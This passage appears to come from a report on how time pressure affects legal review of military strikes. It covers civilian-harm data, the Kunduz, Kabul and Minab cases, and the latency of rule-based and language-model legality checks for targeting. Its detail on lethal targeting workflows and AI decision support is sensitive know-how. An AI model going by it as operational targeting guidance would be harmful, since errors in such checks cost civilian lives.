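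The Lieber Institute article applies similar reasoning to information. If a force has software designed to reduce uncertainty, a commander who fails to understand or use it may not be assessing the available information in good faith. For example, if new software cuts a search of the no-strike list from ten minutes to five seconds, the staff can no longer cite lack of time as a reason to skip the search, and they have almost ten more minutes for other checks. But they don't have to accept everything the software recommends.

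Armed forces have a serious counterargument, that speed can itself be a military necessity. The tribunal that tried Rendulic said necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy with the "least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". A slow army may lose soldiers whom a faster one would have saved, and a longer war may kill more civilians. Breaking Defense reported in 2021 that General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, expected future chances to discuss legality around a map board to be "few and far between". Neither he nor the speakers who followed him had a solution.

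But the tribunal's definition also makes necessity "subject to the laws of war", as Schmitt points out in an earlier essay. The German generals had argued that necessity justified killing civilians in reprisal, and the tribunal rejected the argument. A commander may therefore consider the military consequences of delay when deciding which precautions are feasible, but cannot use them to justify an attack that the law prohibits. The argument from speed is strong if waiting would let a gun fire again, but weak if waiting would only mean hitting 800 targets today instead of 1,000 and nobody can say what difference the other 200 would make before tomorrow.

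### A gun 50 kilometres away

Artillery counterfire, or firing at the enemy's guns and rocket launchers, is a good test of these rules because the enemy causes much of the time pressure. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, the field artillery officer and law student who wrote the Lieber Institute article, distinguishes two forms. Proactive counterfire hits a gun before it can fire, while reactive counterfire usually targets one that has revealed its position by firing.

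In the Lieber Institute example, the enemy weapon is 50 kilometres from an American rocket launcher, and a rocket takes about a minute to get there. Before launch, the staff have to validate the detection, make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way, get approval and send the order, which takes one to two minutes at best. The whole response therefore takes two to three minutes, and the enemy crew may drive off sooner. Any legal check has to fit into the same one or two minutes before launch.

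Some of the legal work is easy, since an enemy gun is plainly a military objective. But the radar calculates only where the shell came from, not what surrounds that point or whether the gun is still there.

Suppose the point is a car park beside a block of flats. In 90 seconds the staff could compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, look at any drone footage they already have, and choose one guided rocket rather than a salvo, but they could not watch the flats for an hour to count the residents. Ezekannagha concludes that the law tolerates reduced precautions in reactive counterfire as long as commanders decide in good faith. The law does excuse the staff from the hour of watching, but good faith alone is not enough. The staff must still do the checks that fit into 90 seconds, and the commander must hold fire if the expected deaths in the flats would be excessive compared with the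 value of destroying one gun.

Delay can also make the strike harder to justify. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the gun will still be in the car park when a rocket lands after two minutes, but only a 30% chance after six. The expected military advantage falls by two-thirds, while the people in the flats are in just as much danger. A commander who receives approval after six minutes can't rely on the proportionality judgement made at two minutes.

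Some checks are missed through the force's own fault, not because the enemy fires and moves. For example, the staff cannot search the no-strike list if nobody loaded it into the system. Ezekannagha warns that a force that neglects such procedures risks breaking the law systematically, even if each commander acts in good faith. She also expects AI tools to give commanders more context in the same few minutes. One such tool is TITAN, an Army ground station designed to combine radar detections with other intelligence. However, her article mostly describes what the tools are meant to do and gives no error rates for these checks.

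In Ezekannagha's analysis, the law requires more of analysts who find the same gun in a barn the evening before it is due to fire, because they have time to watch the barn, count the people in the farmhouse and look for a safer angle of attack. The same holds for a dynamic strike when no immediate counterfire is necessary. An army that can approve reactive counterfire in 90 seconds cannot apply the same check to the barn just because its procedures make that possible.

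## Do reviews by people get worse when they are hurried?

Hurried reviews are probably worse, but most of the evidence is indirect. Investigators have compared hurried strikes with planned ones, not the legal reviews themselves, and the strikes differ in many ways besides the time available. Some experiments have varied how long people had to decide, but the participants were civilian volunteers making simpler choices than a judge advocate faces.

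### Civilian harm by type of strike

Huntley reviewed the main reports on civilian deaths from US airstrikes up to 2022. He writes that, according to these reports, fatal mistakes were more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones.

Human Rights Watch's *"Troops in Contact"* (2008) counted 35 airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007 that killed civilians, with at least 437 deaths in total. Only two of the 35 were planned strikes, one in each year. Most of the others were rapid responses, often in support of ground troops in a fight.

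These figures leave out the strikes that killed no civilians. If 94% of all strikes in those years were dynamic, we would expect about 33 out of 35 even if both kinds were equally dangerous. If the share was 85%, Jones's figure for the later campaign against the Islamic State, a dynamic strike was about three times as likely to kill civilians as a planned one. But that ratio depends heavily on there being two planned strikes among the 35. With three, it would fall to about two, and with one, it would rise to six.

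*The New York Times* had much more material for its 2021 investigation of the air war in Iraq and Syria. Its reporter Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties and visited about 100 of the sites. At those sites, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Huntley notes that the series also highlighted the disparity in civilian deaths from dynamic strikes. However, the Pentagon begins an assessment only after someone reports harm, so the assessments have the same gap as the Afghan count.

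In December 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a study of civilian casualties from US air and artillery strikes between 2015 and 2017. The Department of Defense says it focused on operations against the Islamic State, in Afghanistan and in Libya. A heavily redacted version came out in 2019. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, the study found that civilians die mainly because they are bystanders in an attack on real enemies or because somebody mistakes them for enemies. It concluded that the positive identification process had enough guidance and did not add to the risk. The Cipher Brief reports that the study also found clear written guidance for both deliberate and dynamic strikes, and did not find letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes to be a major reason for the rise in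 casualties in the campaign against the Islamic State.

Two members of the study group disagreed in a footnote, saying that misidentification was a main cause of civilian casualties. They added that a study based on interviews would be unlikely to detect it, because people who misidentify a target generally don't know they have. They seem to be right. A pilot who bombs a family he mistakes for fighters will report a successful strike unless someone on the ground corrects him. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, also called the study too narrow to establish the main causes of civilian deaths.

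Congress then asked for an independent assessment, which the RAND Corporation carried out. For *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 officials, military planners and aid workers. They also analysed a random sample from the more than 3,000 casualty assessments, investigation files and strike records they had collected. They focused mainly on what the Pentagon does after a strike, and found that its investigation files varied so much in detail that the root causes of harm were hard to analyse.

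They also give reasons to distrust the totals. Outsiders reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon acknowledged for 2015–17. For the battle of Raqqa in 2017, the US-led coalition counted 240 civilians killed or wounded, while a group of Syrian and international organisations put the number between 774 and 1,600. Any comparison of dynamic and deliberate strikes therefore depends on whose count one uses and on whether people notice the victims of one kind of strike more often.

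### What comes with the hurry

Even if dynamic strikes were three times as likely to kill civilians, lack of time might not be the reason. Huntley points out that deliberate targets are often plainly military, such as a base or a tank. When one is unclear, the staff can watch it for longer, request more intelligence and choose from a wider range of weapons. Dynamic targets are often hard to identify, especially in a city where the enemy uses civilian buildings. The commander also has only the aircraft and sensors immediately available. If nobody has already collected information about how civilians move around the area, the staff have to estimate collateral damage without it.

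The kind of enemy also matters. The Islamic State had few established bases and no clearly marked equipment, so US forces could rarely schedule strikes against it. Huntley therefore argues that a large number of dynamic strikes should not by itself arouse suspicion. Even with more time, the Islamic State would have been harder to identify than an enemy with clearly marked equipment.

Raqqa combined most of these problems. *Civilian Casualties*, an article on RAND's study of the battle, reports that the vast majority of the airstrikes were dynamic. Fighters on the ground often called them in, which left little time to reduce the risk to civilians. But according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), the study found that the major causes of civilian casualties were conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence. Time and intelligence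 are hard to separate here, since with an extra hour a drone might have found a family in a cellar, or might still have missed them.

Huntley notes that several reports found strikes to defend partner forces especially risky in Syria, where there were often no US troops there to check what the partners said. A lawyer who spends an hour on such a request instead of a minute may still have only the partner's word for who is in the building.

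Some self-defence strikes kill civilians even when the attackers have identified the enemy correctly. On the night of 2–3 November 2016, US and Afghan troops went into the Afghan village of Boz to capture Taliban leaders. Fighters shot at them from several civilian houses, and the troops took casualties and called in American aircraft. The strikes killed 33 civilians and wounded 27, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Self Defense Strikes in Afghanistan Killed 33 Civilians*. The troops had not seen the civilians. The raid was planned, so part of the remedy may have been to find out beforehand who lived there.

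An inquiry into another strike did blame time for a miscount. On 1 April 2018, US forces hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia that was thought to be carrying four men from the armed group al-Shabaab. When analysts reviewed the video afterward, they concluded that five adults and a child had got in, and that the strike had killed a woman and the child. The investigating officer called time the biggest factor in the corrected count, because analysts could replay the video methodically after the strike, while the team on duty had felt pressure to give a count as quickly as possible. The officer recommended that senior analysts remind each shift that accuracy matters more than speed.

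The El Buur strike had other problems besides hurry. The analysts had disagreed before the strike about how many people were in the vehicle, and nobody told the commander. Some of the team had no experience with drone video. Several reviews of the footage, including some after the strike, missed the woman and child before much more experienced analysts spotted them. So more time helped mainly because people with the right skills could use it.

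### Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

In three well-known errors, US forces attacked civilians they had mistaken for a military target, and time mattered differently in each.

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the findings of the military's inquiry that November. The crew had taken off more than an hour early to help troops in a fight, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. They meant to hit a Taliban-held government building, but the coordinates led them to an open field, so they picked the nearest large building that roughly matched a description from the ground. That building was the hospital, where they saw no hostile activity.

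About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. They believed the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. Twelve minutes into the attack, Médecins Sans Frontières reached a US officer by telephone, and it took the staff another 17 minutes to realise what was happening.

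Hurry explains why the gunship had no list on board, and it helps explain why headquarters did not stop the attack. But a minute is enough to compare two sets of coordinates if somebody is ready to do it. The staff were also wrong about the emergency, since nobody was shooting from the hospital. Campbell also blamed fatigue, because the special forces soldiers in Kunduz had been fighting for days.

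US forces had much longer to watch their target before a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at the airport. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* describes eight hours of surveillance before the strike, which hit a white Toyota in a residential courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and one of his stops was its office. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Central Command at first called the attack self-defence against an "imminent" threat to the airport.

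The people watching Ahmadi mistook water jugs in his car for explosives, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The inspector general who investigated the strike cited confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team suspected that Ahmadi was a bomber, each stop and each container looked like further proof, so eight hours of watching gave them more to misread. Someone assigned to argue that he was an ordinary commuter might have helped more than another eight hours of watching.

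But the last part of the operation was quick. The car turned into the courtyard, family members came out to meet it, and the team had little time to check who was there. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. A slower final check might therefore have saved the children even if the team still believed that Ahmadi was a bomber.

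The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026 is the most useful of the three cases for separating time pressure from other causes, because it hit a fixed site at the start of a planned campaign. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the US midterm elections at the earliest. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR has confirmed that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible. Most of the other details come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

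The public official findings come from a UN-backed mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. The death toll remains uncertain. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

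By these accounts, US forces planned the strike using outdated data. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that much of the intelligence on the opening targets, including the Revolutionary Guards site beside the school, was more than ten years old. By 2018, satellite images showed the wall between the school and the compound, a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019, a US analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main target-development database, so the note never reached the people who chose what to strike.

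The final checks were still hurried. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used Maven to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some of them expected the software to catch old or conflicting intelligence. CNN's sources said that the target-development platform displayed alerts about records that needed rechecking, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

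The Minab strike was therefore hurried, but it also shows that time alone does not prevent error. The wrong entry stayed in the database for years, and a lawyer who spent a week on the file would still have read that the building belonged to a military compound. An extra day in February would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at a recent image. The hurry removed the last good chance of somebody doing so, since the alerts would have given staff a reason to look.

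| Strike | Time available | What people got wrong | What could have revealed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | About a minute at headquarters before firing | Took a hospital for a building the Taliban held | The hospital's entry on the no-strike list |
| Kabul, 2021 | Eight hours of surveillance, then a brief look at the courtyard | Took an aid worker for a bomber | The identity of his office, and the child on the video |
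| Minab, 2026 | Years to correct the record, then shortened final checks | Took a school for part of a military compound | The analyst's note of 2019, or a recent image |

In Kunduz and Minab, the crucial fact was already in an American database. But these are notorious failures, and nobody publishes a comparable list of bad strikes that a hurried lawyer stopped, so the three cases can show how reviews fail but not how often they fail.

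### Experiments on time pressure

An experiment can separate time from other causes by giving people the same problem with different deadlines. In the best-known experiment on military proportionality, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked military officers and experts in the law and ethics of war how much civilian harm would be acceptable in hypothetical attacks. They were testing whether the experts agreed with one another, and found that their answers differed widely. They did not compare hurried experts with unhurried ones.

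Their result still matters here because, if experts disagree widely without a deadline, it is hard to say when a hurried answer is worse than a slow one. More time may help a lawyer find out how many people are in a building, but two lawyers may still disagree about how many deaths destroying a fuel depot would justify.

Studies of weapon recognition have varied time more directly. In *Prejudice and Perception*, Keith Payne (2001) briefly showed volunteers a Black or white face, followed by a gun or a hand tool, and asked them which object they had seen. When they could answer at their own pace, they made few mistakes, but they recognised guns faster after a Black face. In a second experiment, volunteers had half a second to answer. They made many more mistakes, and were more likely to call a tool a gun if the face had been Black.

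Correll and colleagues (2002) found something similar in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, where video game players had to decide whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a harmless object. When players had 850 milliseconds to respond, they showed racial bias mainly in their reaction times. In a second study, which allowed 630 milliseconds, the bias also appeared in their mistakes. These results apply much better to a soldier at a checkpoint than to a lawyer in an operations centre, who has minutes and can ask questions. But they suggest that people rely more on what they already expect when they have less time to look, and the analysts watching the Toyota in Kabul had strong expectations.

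The evidence on moral judgement is mixed. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, asked people whether it was acceptable to harm one person in order to save several. Some had eight seconds to answer and others had three minutes. In the hardest dilemmas, the hurried group was less willing to accept the harm. If that carried over to targeting, haste would make people more reluctant to kill bystanders for a military gain, whereas critics of fast targeting fear the opposite. But Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested about 1,400 people in three countries and found that time pressure had no effect on moral judgement. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how judge advocates would behave.

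Patent examiners are a closer comparison in one respect, because they check professionally whether something meets a legal standard. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied them in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* They used data from real examinations, where the time allowed varied because the US patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion. With fewer hours per application, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, raised fewer time-consuming objections, and granted more patents.

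An examiner has to find and explain a reason to refuse a patent, so having less time makes approval more likely. A lawyer is in much the same position if a strike will go ahead unless the lawyer objects. If the commander instead waits for the lawyer to say that the strike is lawful, lack of time could lead to more refusals. The patent study gives some reason to think that hurry makes legal review shallower. Whether it also makes review more permissive probably depends on whether the lawyer has to justify an objection or an approval.

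### How hurry changes legal advice

In *The Kill Chain (II)*, a chapter of his book on military lawyers, Jones argues that dynamic targeting affects both whether lawyers can give advice at all and what they advise. He examines close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, and strikes for troops already in a fight. The people involved have to interpret the law and the battle at the same time, while the targets are moving. They must decide very quickly whether a threat is imminent, whether a strike counts as self-defence and whether it would be proportionate.

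If analysts suspect that fighters are using a farmhouse, a lawyer with a day to advise can ask how the analysts know, which families live there, and whether the force could wait until the men leave. If a patrol then comes under fire from the farmhouse, the lawyer has perhaps two minutes, and the main questions are whether the patrol is in danger and whether a smaller weapon would stop the shooting. The earlier questions still matter legally, but there is little chance of answering them. In Boz, the patrol was in danger, and the most important fact for the civilians was who else was in the houses.

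Jones argues that fast targeting creates military "necessities" of its own, and that the law gives the people involved considerable latitude in interpreting them. Words such as "imminent" can cover more or fewer cases, even when nobody is deliberately stretching the self-defence label. He links this latitude to harm, and says that dynamic targeting accounts for a high proportion of both civilian casualties and deaths from friendly fire. This is again a share of the total rather than a rate per strike, so we can't tell from it how many of these casualties a slower legal review would have prevented.

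His evidence about the advice itself is more persuasive because he interviewed the people who gave and received it. A lawyer who says after 90 seconds that a patrol may defend itself can be correct, but has answered a much narrower question than a lawyer who spent the previous day finding out who lived in the farmhouse.

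## What would a machine legality check do, and how long would it take?

A machine legality review could take from a fraction of a second to nearly half an hour, not including the time needed to collect the facts. The quickest designs apply fixed rules to facts that people or sensors have already supplied. A language model takes longer because it writes its answer one fragment at a time, and much longer if it first works through the problem in writing. The public examples are mostly prototypes and proposals.

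### Rules written as code

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. The US Army's research office paid for the work. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It blocks any attack that breaks a rule.

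The designers wrote each rule as a "constraint", a record that gives the rule's source, such as the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement, and a plain description for human readers. The record also states whether the rule forbids or requires an attack and whether it applies to the current mission. Its most important field holds a logical condition that the software can test. For example, the rule protecting cultural property forbids an attack if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

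Rules from the law of armed conflict stay in a permanent store, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules of engagement go into a temporary store for each mission. When the robot's control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
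2. It compares the robot's certainty about the target with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot may not attack, but it could move in for a better look.
3. It tests every active prohibition and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the attack if they don't. This is stricter than the law, which allows attacks on lawful targets without requiring them.
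5. It searches through weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, then checks whether that harm is acceptable.

For the last check, the governor uses a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. A target at the lowest level of necessity justifies no collateral damage, while one at the highest level justifies even "high" damage. The designers invented these values for the demonstration. In a real system, whoever filled in the table would make the proportionality judgements in advance, and the software would only look them up.

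Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. A lawyer might have disagreed, since being in a cemetery does not by itself make fighters immune from attack.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions from which a bomb would damage either building. It then found a position from which a 500-pound guided bomb would spare both, although the people in the taxi might still have died.

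These scenarios show that software can apply written rules consistently when it has the right facts. But the simulation supplied those facts, including the location of the hospital. The designers acknowledged that they had assumed machines would one day be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty. A governor that relied on the outdated database entry for the Minab school would have treated the building as part of a military compound. A governor might have done better in Kunduz, because a rule can compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list.

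Arkin's team did not report how long the governor took. Testing a few dozen logical conditions should take a computer far less than a second, though searching through many weapons and positions could take longer. The governor collects new evidence each time the control software proposes an action. This could help an attacker meet the duty to cancel a strike when circumstances change, if the sensors detect the change.

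### A network trained on past missions

People have to write the governor's rules and update them when the rules of engagement change. Coppersmith proposed in *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* (2019) that the US Air Force instead train a neural network on operations law. He was a reserve colonel attached to US Cyber Command's legal office and ran a software company. He argued that human lawyers would struggle to keep up with autonomous weapons, so the weapons would need legal advice from software that worked at the same speed.

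He suggested training the network on records of past missions. US forces averaged more than 20,000 combat sorties a year in Iraq and Syria between 2015 and 2017. For each sortie, the network would take in the outcome and the conditions, including the rules of engagement in force. It would extrapolate to new missions, adjusting its advice to the weapon and the region. Staff could change the rules of engagement for every system in a war zone at once. The network could also flag conflicting or missing authorities for a person to resolve.

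Coppersmith describes no prototype and gives no time for reviewing a strike. His most striking example of speed is a commercial program that searches land registry records for problems with property deals. It does in about two seconds what took a team of junior lawyers two weeks, but the facts it needs are already in the records. A network that only had to output a verdict on a strike would probably be just as quick once somebody had given it the facts.

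The training data would be a serious problem. Mission records show what a crew did and what it believed it hit, but not necessarily whether the strike was lawful. Crews often don't find out that they misidentified a target, so a network trained on these records could learn to approve similar mistakes.

Coppersmith concedes that even the programmers may not understand how such a network reaches a decision. If it produces something unexpected, its users can't tell whether the result is a clever solution or a mistake. He proposes keeping the system within the commander's broad intent and having it refer exceptions to people. That works only if the system can recognise an exception, which is hardest when it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

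### An assistant for judge advocates

A more modest design would help human lawyers review their files faster. VISIMO (2022), a Pittsburgh software company, announced in January of that year that it had won an Air Force research award to develop a legal assistant with the US Military Academy at West Point. According to Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates*, the first-phase award was for a tool that would analyse both text and images. VISIMO's chief data scientist argued that the largely manual review of decisions to use force put troops in danger.

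Alex Heit, a vice president at the company, told Federal News Network that the tool would work on targeting packages, the images and slide decks that staff already prepare for a strike. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, said it would pick out the information that lawyers most needed to see. Heit imagined the tool might report that it had verified the target and that the next step was lawful, but a person would still make the decision. He mentioned the strike on the Kunduz hospital as a mistake that another review might have caught.

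At the time of that interview, the partners were still building a proof of concept and had not chosen a data set. Since then, neither the company nor the Air Force appears to have announced a finished product or published figures for the tool's speed or accuracy. The project may have ended quietly, as many small research awards do.

Some later work in this area has different aims. G2Xchange lists an Air Force funding topic for AI that would automate data management and other work at a legal office in Washington. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes software at West Point that gives tactical decisions an ethical score. The software is for training leaders, so its scores aren't needed during a battle.

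### Tools that check for civilians

Other Pentagon tools collect or check facts for a review and leave the legal judgement to people. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes two such tools. The centre, which is the department's main office for reducing civilian harm, worked on both in the 2025 financial year. One adds information about civilians to the maps in Maven, where staff can use it for targeting and planning. The other is a prototype assistant that combines AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, with the centre's knowledge base on civilian harm.

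The centre worked with a company to connect the assistant to Maven and tried it in an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon. The centre reported that civil affairs staff needed 97% less time to validate information about the civilian environment. Three other Army corps then asked for access to improved versions.

A 97% cut means the work went about 33 times as fast, but the department did not say how long it took before. If it took ten hours, it now takes 18 minutes, which is useful for planned strikes but too slow for a launcher that will disappear within five minutes. If it took one hour, it now takes less than two minutes.

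The department gave no accuracy figure either. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. A tool that marked every record as valid without checking it would save more than 97%. To judge the assistant, an outsider would need to know how many false records it accepted and how many true ones it rejected, compared with staff who had more time.

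The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine in 2025, according to the same report. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) quotes a defence official who thought the Maven tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection". The tool may do that, but the cuts also left fewer specialists to maintain the assistant's knowledge base and notice its mistakes.

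*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes software demonstrated by Palantir that combines several data sources to show whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target building. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that getting a target in Syria approved in 2015 could take over 45 days. He blamed restrictions that barred strikes on some targets unless planners were 100% certain of causing no collateral damage. Software could shorten such a delay by finding better evidence, but it cannot offer 100% certainty, so commanders would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

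*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American research organisation CNA, suggests tools that would continue to monitor the scene after the first review. One would send an alert when new people appeared near the target. Another would detect differences between the current scene and the one staff used for the collateral damage estimate. An alert about the child in the Kabul video might have helped if somebody with the authority to stop the strike had noticed it.

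### The five parts of the delay

The designs that use a language model are the slowest, and their latency has five parts:

*latency = gathering the facts + reading them in + reasoning + writing the answer + a person reading it*

The check begins with gathering the coordinates, images and reports in one place. The model then converts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them together. It generates its output one token at a time. A model with extended reasoning generates a long working text before the answer. If the result is advice, a lawyer or commander has to read it.

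Suppose the facts are already in one place and the model generates 80 tokens a second. A 300-token answer takes about four seconds to generate. If the model first generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning, that adds 100 seconds. The answer is about 225 words long, so a person who reads 240 words a minute needs 56 seconds to read it. The whole check takes about a minute without reasoning, or two minutes and 40 seconds with it, plus the time the model takes to read the file.

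The speed of 80 tokens a second is an assumption for a hosted model, which runs in a data centre and answers over a network. It is close to the 89.7 tokens a second that *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) cites for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Hosted speeds vary with the model and the number of users, so a real check could easily run at half or twice the assumed speed. The reading speed is also an assumption, and a tired officer listening to two radios may need longer.

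A model can answer faster if it doesn't have to write anything. *JET* (2026) gives a model a fixed list of possible answers, calculates the probability the model assigns to each, and picks the most probable. It reports roughly two to five such choices a second on a single desktop graphics card. For a proposed strike, the options might be "lawful", "unlawful" and "ask a lawyer". This method could suit an automatic check that an order must pass, but it gives the lawyer no explanation to examine.

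### Models on field hardware

A unit in the field may have no reliable connection to a data centre because the enemy is jamming it or the unit is keeping radio silence. The unit would then have to run a smaller model on a computer it carries. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a model adapted for military work and designed to run on devices with no outside connection. In its developers' own tests, the model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on most military tasks. The tests covered combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, so they don't show how well it would review a strike.

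Field hardware is much slower. Kubwimana and Huang measured how fast models ran on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles that runs on at most 60 watts. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) generated about ten tokens a second, and one with 14 billion generated just over five. *LMMR* (2026) reports a more recent test in which a small model generated nearly 20 tokens a second on a Jetson Orin.

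The table applies these speeds to the same 300-token answer and 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The totals include 56 seconds for a person to read the answer, but not the time to gather the facts and input them.

| Model | Tokens a second | Writing the answer | Reasoning | Total without reasoning | Total with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted (assumed speed) | 80 | 4 seconds | 100 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 40 s |
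| Small model on Orin | 20 | 15 seconds | 7 minutes | 71 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 8 billion parameters on Orin | 10 | 30 seconds | 13 minutes | 86 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 14 billion parameters on Orin | 5 | 56 seconds | 25 minutes | 112 seconds | 27 minutes |

Even the slowest of these models finishes in under two minutes without reasoning, but with 8,000 tokens of reasoning, none of the field models could finish within a five-minute decision window. Some problems need less reasoning than that. Kubwimana and Huang found that, on 150 multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.5 seconds per question without reasoning, while a reasoning model of the same size averaged 143 seconds.

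Reading the facts is usually a small part of the delay. In the same study, reasoning models spent more than 99% of the time generating text, but the questions were short, and a target file may be long. By Kubwimana and Huang's formula, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 seconds to read 2,000 tokens and about 12.5 seconds to read 4,000, because part of the work grows with the square of the length. If the formula held for a 20,000-token file, reading it would take over four and a half minutes. Staff with a field computer would therefore have a good reason to send the model only the pages it needs, but they might leave out a relevant page, such as one that mentions a school.

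Heat can slow a small computer further. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) tested an image-and-language model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. When the model ran on the main processor, the computer began to overheat after about 15 minutes, and generation slowed by about 24%. A separate AI chip on the same computer stayed cool and kept its speed, and the Jetson also tested did not overheat. Depending on the hardware, a check that takes one minute in a laboratory could take longer after an hour of continuous use in a hot vehicle.

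Running several checks together finishes the whole batch sooner but can slow each answer. Kubwimana and Huang gave a very small model the same set of problems on the Orin, first one at a time and then 30 at a time. Running 30 at a time cut the total from 73 minutes to under seven, but each answer appeared at about half the speed, 21 tokens a second instead of 44. Batching therefore suits a headquarters with a backlog, while a crew chasing one launcher is better off running its check alone.

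### When a faster model doesn't help

In the hosted example without reasoning, the lawyer's reading takes 56 of the 60 seconds. Doubling the model's speed would save two seconds. Cutting the answer from 225 words to 25 would save about 50 seconds, but the lawyer would see much less of the argument. With reasoning, the model takes longer than the lawyer once it generates more than about 4,200 reasoning tokens at 80 tokens a second, or 260 at ten tokens a second.

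Gathering facts can take far longer than either. Finding the relevant facts takes time even when they are in stored documents. In *LMMR*, selecting evidence took 1.08 seconds on a powerful server, followed by 0.46 seconds to read it in and 0.37 seconds to write a very short answer on the Jetson.

In the field, information also has to travel between people and systems. In an early Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system passed its location to a Marine missile unit. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, this handover took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. After several years of work on the system, it took less than a minute. Before that improvement, cutting a legality check from two minutes to four seconds would have made no practical difference.

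Other information still moves slowly. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that logistics data from small units can be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time it reaches a corps headquarters. That delay affects supply data, but news that families have moved into an empty building could travel through the same headquarters just as slowly. Just Security adds that the military has spent heavily on intelligence about its enemies while neglecting data on humanitarian organisations, electricity networks and civilian harm. The model cannot retrieve such data if nobody has collected it.

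The launcher described earlier will be back in its tunnel five minutes after a drone spots it. If the staff already have its coordinates, the no-strike list and recent images, a hosted check without reasoning leaves four minutes for the decision and the strike. A check with 8,000 tokens of reasoning leaves two minutes and 20 seconds, which may be too little once the missile's flight time is counted. If the drone needs four minutes to circle back for a second look at the courtyard beside the launcher, that look and even the quick check together take all five minutes. Making the model ten times as fast would then save about three seconds.

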